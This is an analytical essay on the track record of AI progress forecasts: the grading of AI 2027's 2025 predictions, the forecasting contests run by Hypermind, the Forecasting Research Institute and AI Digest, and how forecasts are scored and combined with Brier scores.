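Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%.

An invented example shows why the two methods give different results. Suppose seven compute predictions each score 0.9, and four other categories contain two predictions each, all scoring 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.69 and the average over categories is 0.58, because compute makes up seven of the 15 predictions but only one of the five categories.

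Lifland and Kokotajlo's reason for preferring categories is sound. Most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, so readers would learn little about the main question from a grade dominated by compute. The choice also produced the less flattering result, so deliberate self-promotion is unlikely to explain it. But they still selected the measures, estimated the values nobody could observe, and decided how to combine them. During 2025 they had already moved their forecast dates later, so a grade showing slow progress agreed with their updated views.

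Their marks for the story's qualitative predictions are harder to assess. They judged most of these on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admitted that some descriptions of how companies train models were already true when they wrote them. They also acknowledged a clear miss in the scenario, which had the leader three to nine months ahead when the leading American companies were actually at most about two months apart.

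#### From 65% to 75%

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The increase probably reflects some real acceleration, but the two gradings used different predictions. The August version left out the compute predictions for late 2025 and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified. It also split AI's speed-up of research into separate estimates for public and internal models.

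Lifland and colleagues said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they suspected that a different measure would have. They also found little sign that China had merged its AI projects, a step the scenario described for mid-2026. However, the scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the ECI showed a gap of about four months.

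Applying one multiplier to the rest of the scenario assumes that reality is following the same path more slowly. The part graded so far is fairly ordinary, with better coding tools, larger data centres and more revenue. A good match in 2025 is weak evidence for the later part, which depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development.

### Right inputs and a wrong date

Anyone can check a model's inputs long before its final date. Scott Alexander did this for Cotra's biological-anchors model and Davidson's later one, in a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both models were fairly accurate about how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. This was a considerable success because it amounted to predicting much of the boom in data-centre construction.

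They did much worse on algorithms. Alexander gives the predicted improvement as 30% a year and the actual improvement as 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Matching an old system is relatively easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks. Cotra had said she was least sure of this estimate. A model can therefore get most of its inputs right and still be off by years because of one parameter.

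### Contests and expert panels

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI performance on four benchmarks. The two best known are MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that later models saturated.

The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. Their prediction of a little over 50% for 2025 had surprised Steinhardt, and AI roughly reached that level three years early. On MMLU they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt's follow-up, says that the results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. The ranges were therefore too narrow as well as too low. Steinhardt adds that he and the experts he talked to had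 also underestimated progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict, ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and some "superforecasters", who had proven records of accurate prediction. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups performed about equally on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. They differed on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI went on to achieve:

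| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A later survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, had better results. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

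| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
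| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Even so, respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was already out of date. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would triple at most. Even from Epoch AI's estimate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

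The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

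This miss is less significant than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question is also settled by the best result, so a lucky high score stands even if later scores are lower. The panel was probably too pessimistic, but by less than five years.

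The panel was cautious again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year as 3.4 hours. The best horizon was already 3.1 hours in May. If it kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach 3.4 hours in about two and a half weeks and exceed 10 hours by the end of December. The year isn't over, but Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview would already exceed the panel's median.

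The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on model releases. Many of its questions will take years to resolve.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. The underestimates in 2021 and 2022 were large, but they aren't independent, because both contests used MATH and MMLU. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high. The tendency to underestimate is therefore weaker among people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress, and it would be a mistake to correct every forecast upwards by the same amount.

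Forecasts of real-world effects have also missed in both directions. Revenue grew faster than both the 2025 respondents and *AI 2027* predicted, while public concern grew more slowly. OpenAI also raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from its models, an outcome the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expert training.

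The common complaint that AI does well in tests but disappoints at work has some support, mainly on productivity. Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated how much AI was helping researchers, and in OpenAI's records, progress was much slower on real tasks than on benchmarks when the required success rate was high. Revenue can still rise, because a customer may find a tool worth its price long before it transforms the business.

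### Scoring and combining forecasts

Judging a forecaster requires knowing how likely each prediction was to come true, as well as whether it did. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The Brier score avoids this problem by including the stated probability of each prediction.

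It also shows why combining forecasts helps. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.22. The average of their probabilities is 60%, which scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the average individual score is 0.42 and the combined forecast scores 0.36. The improvement is 0.06 either way, as a general formula explains:

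$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o)^2=(\bar p-o)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the average individual score, and the first term on the right is the score of the averaged forecast. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it can't be negative. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

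Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. The experts gave the MATH result a probability of 21.4%, which scores 0.62, and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, which scores 0.82. The average forecast, about 15%, scores 0.72, about midway between their scores. Adding more people who expected slow progress wouldn't have helped.

Another way to combine forecasts is to take the median, which ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives confident forecasters more influence, and turns the three forecasts above into 64%. Weighting people by their past accuracy makes sense once they have a long enough record, which few AI forecasters have.

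Brier scores are hard to interpret at a glance, so in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began using a version that runs from 0 to 100% and leaves rankings unchanged. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% earns a score of 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. One formula with these properties is 1 − √B, where B is the Brier score. It converts a Brier score of 0.16 to 60%.

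### How much the record can support

Few forecasting questions about AI have resolved, and the easiest to resolve come first. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Such a record contains relatively few long-range forecasts, which are the ones people most want to evaluate.

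Related questions also carry less information than their number suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together. If forecasting errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5. Someone who correctly guessed that a new training method would work could do well on all five.

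Benchmarks can also become unreliable before a forecast resolves. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 82 of its 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A model without prior knowledge of those tests would struggle to score much above 84%, so the predictions of 85% and 88% may have failed partly because of the faulty tests. The resolution for RE-Bench used only five of its seven tasks and left out some of the strongest models. Another question in the 2025 survey, about the risk of AI persuading people, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

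Ambiguous wording makes forecasts hard to interpret even when the evidence is available. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In the summer she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, the launch report for its panel, because it had presented the answers to one question as direct forecasts of events, when the question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge those events.

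Accurate forecasts over one year also do little to show who is right about the next ten. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about what those scores mean for automating work, as Epoch AI says of Lifland and Erdil. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, guessed in February that at the end of 2026 it would still be difficult to be highly confident about whether their predicted takeoff would begin in 2027.
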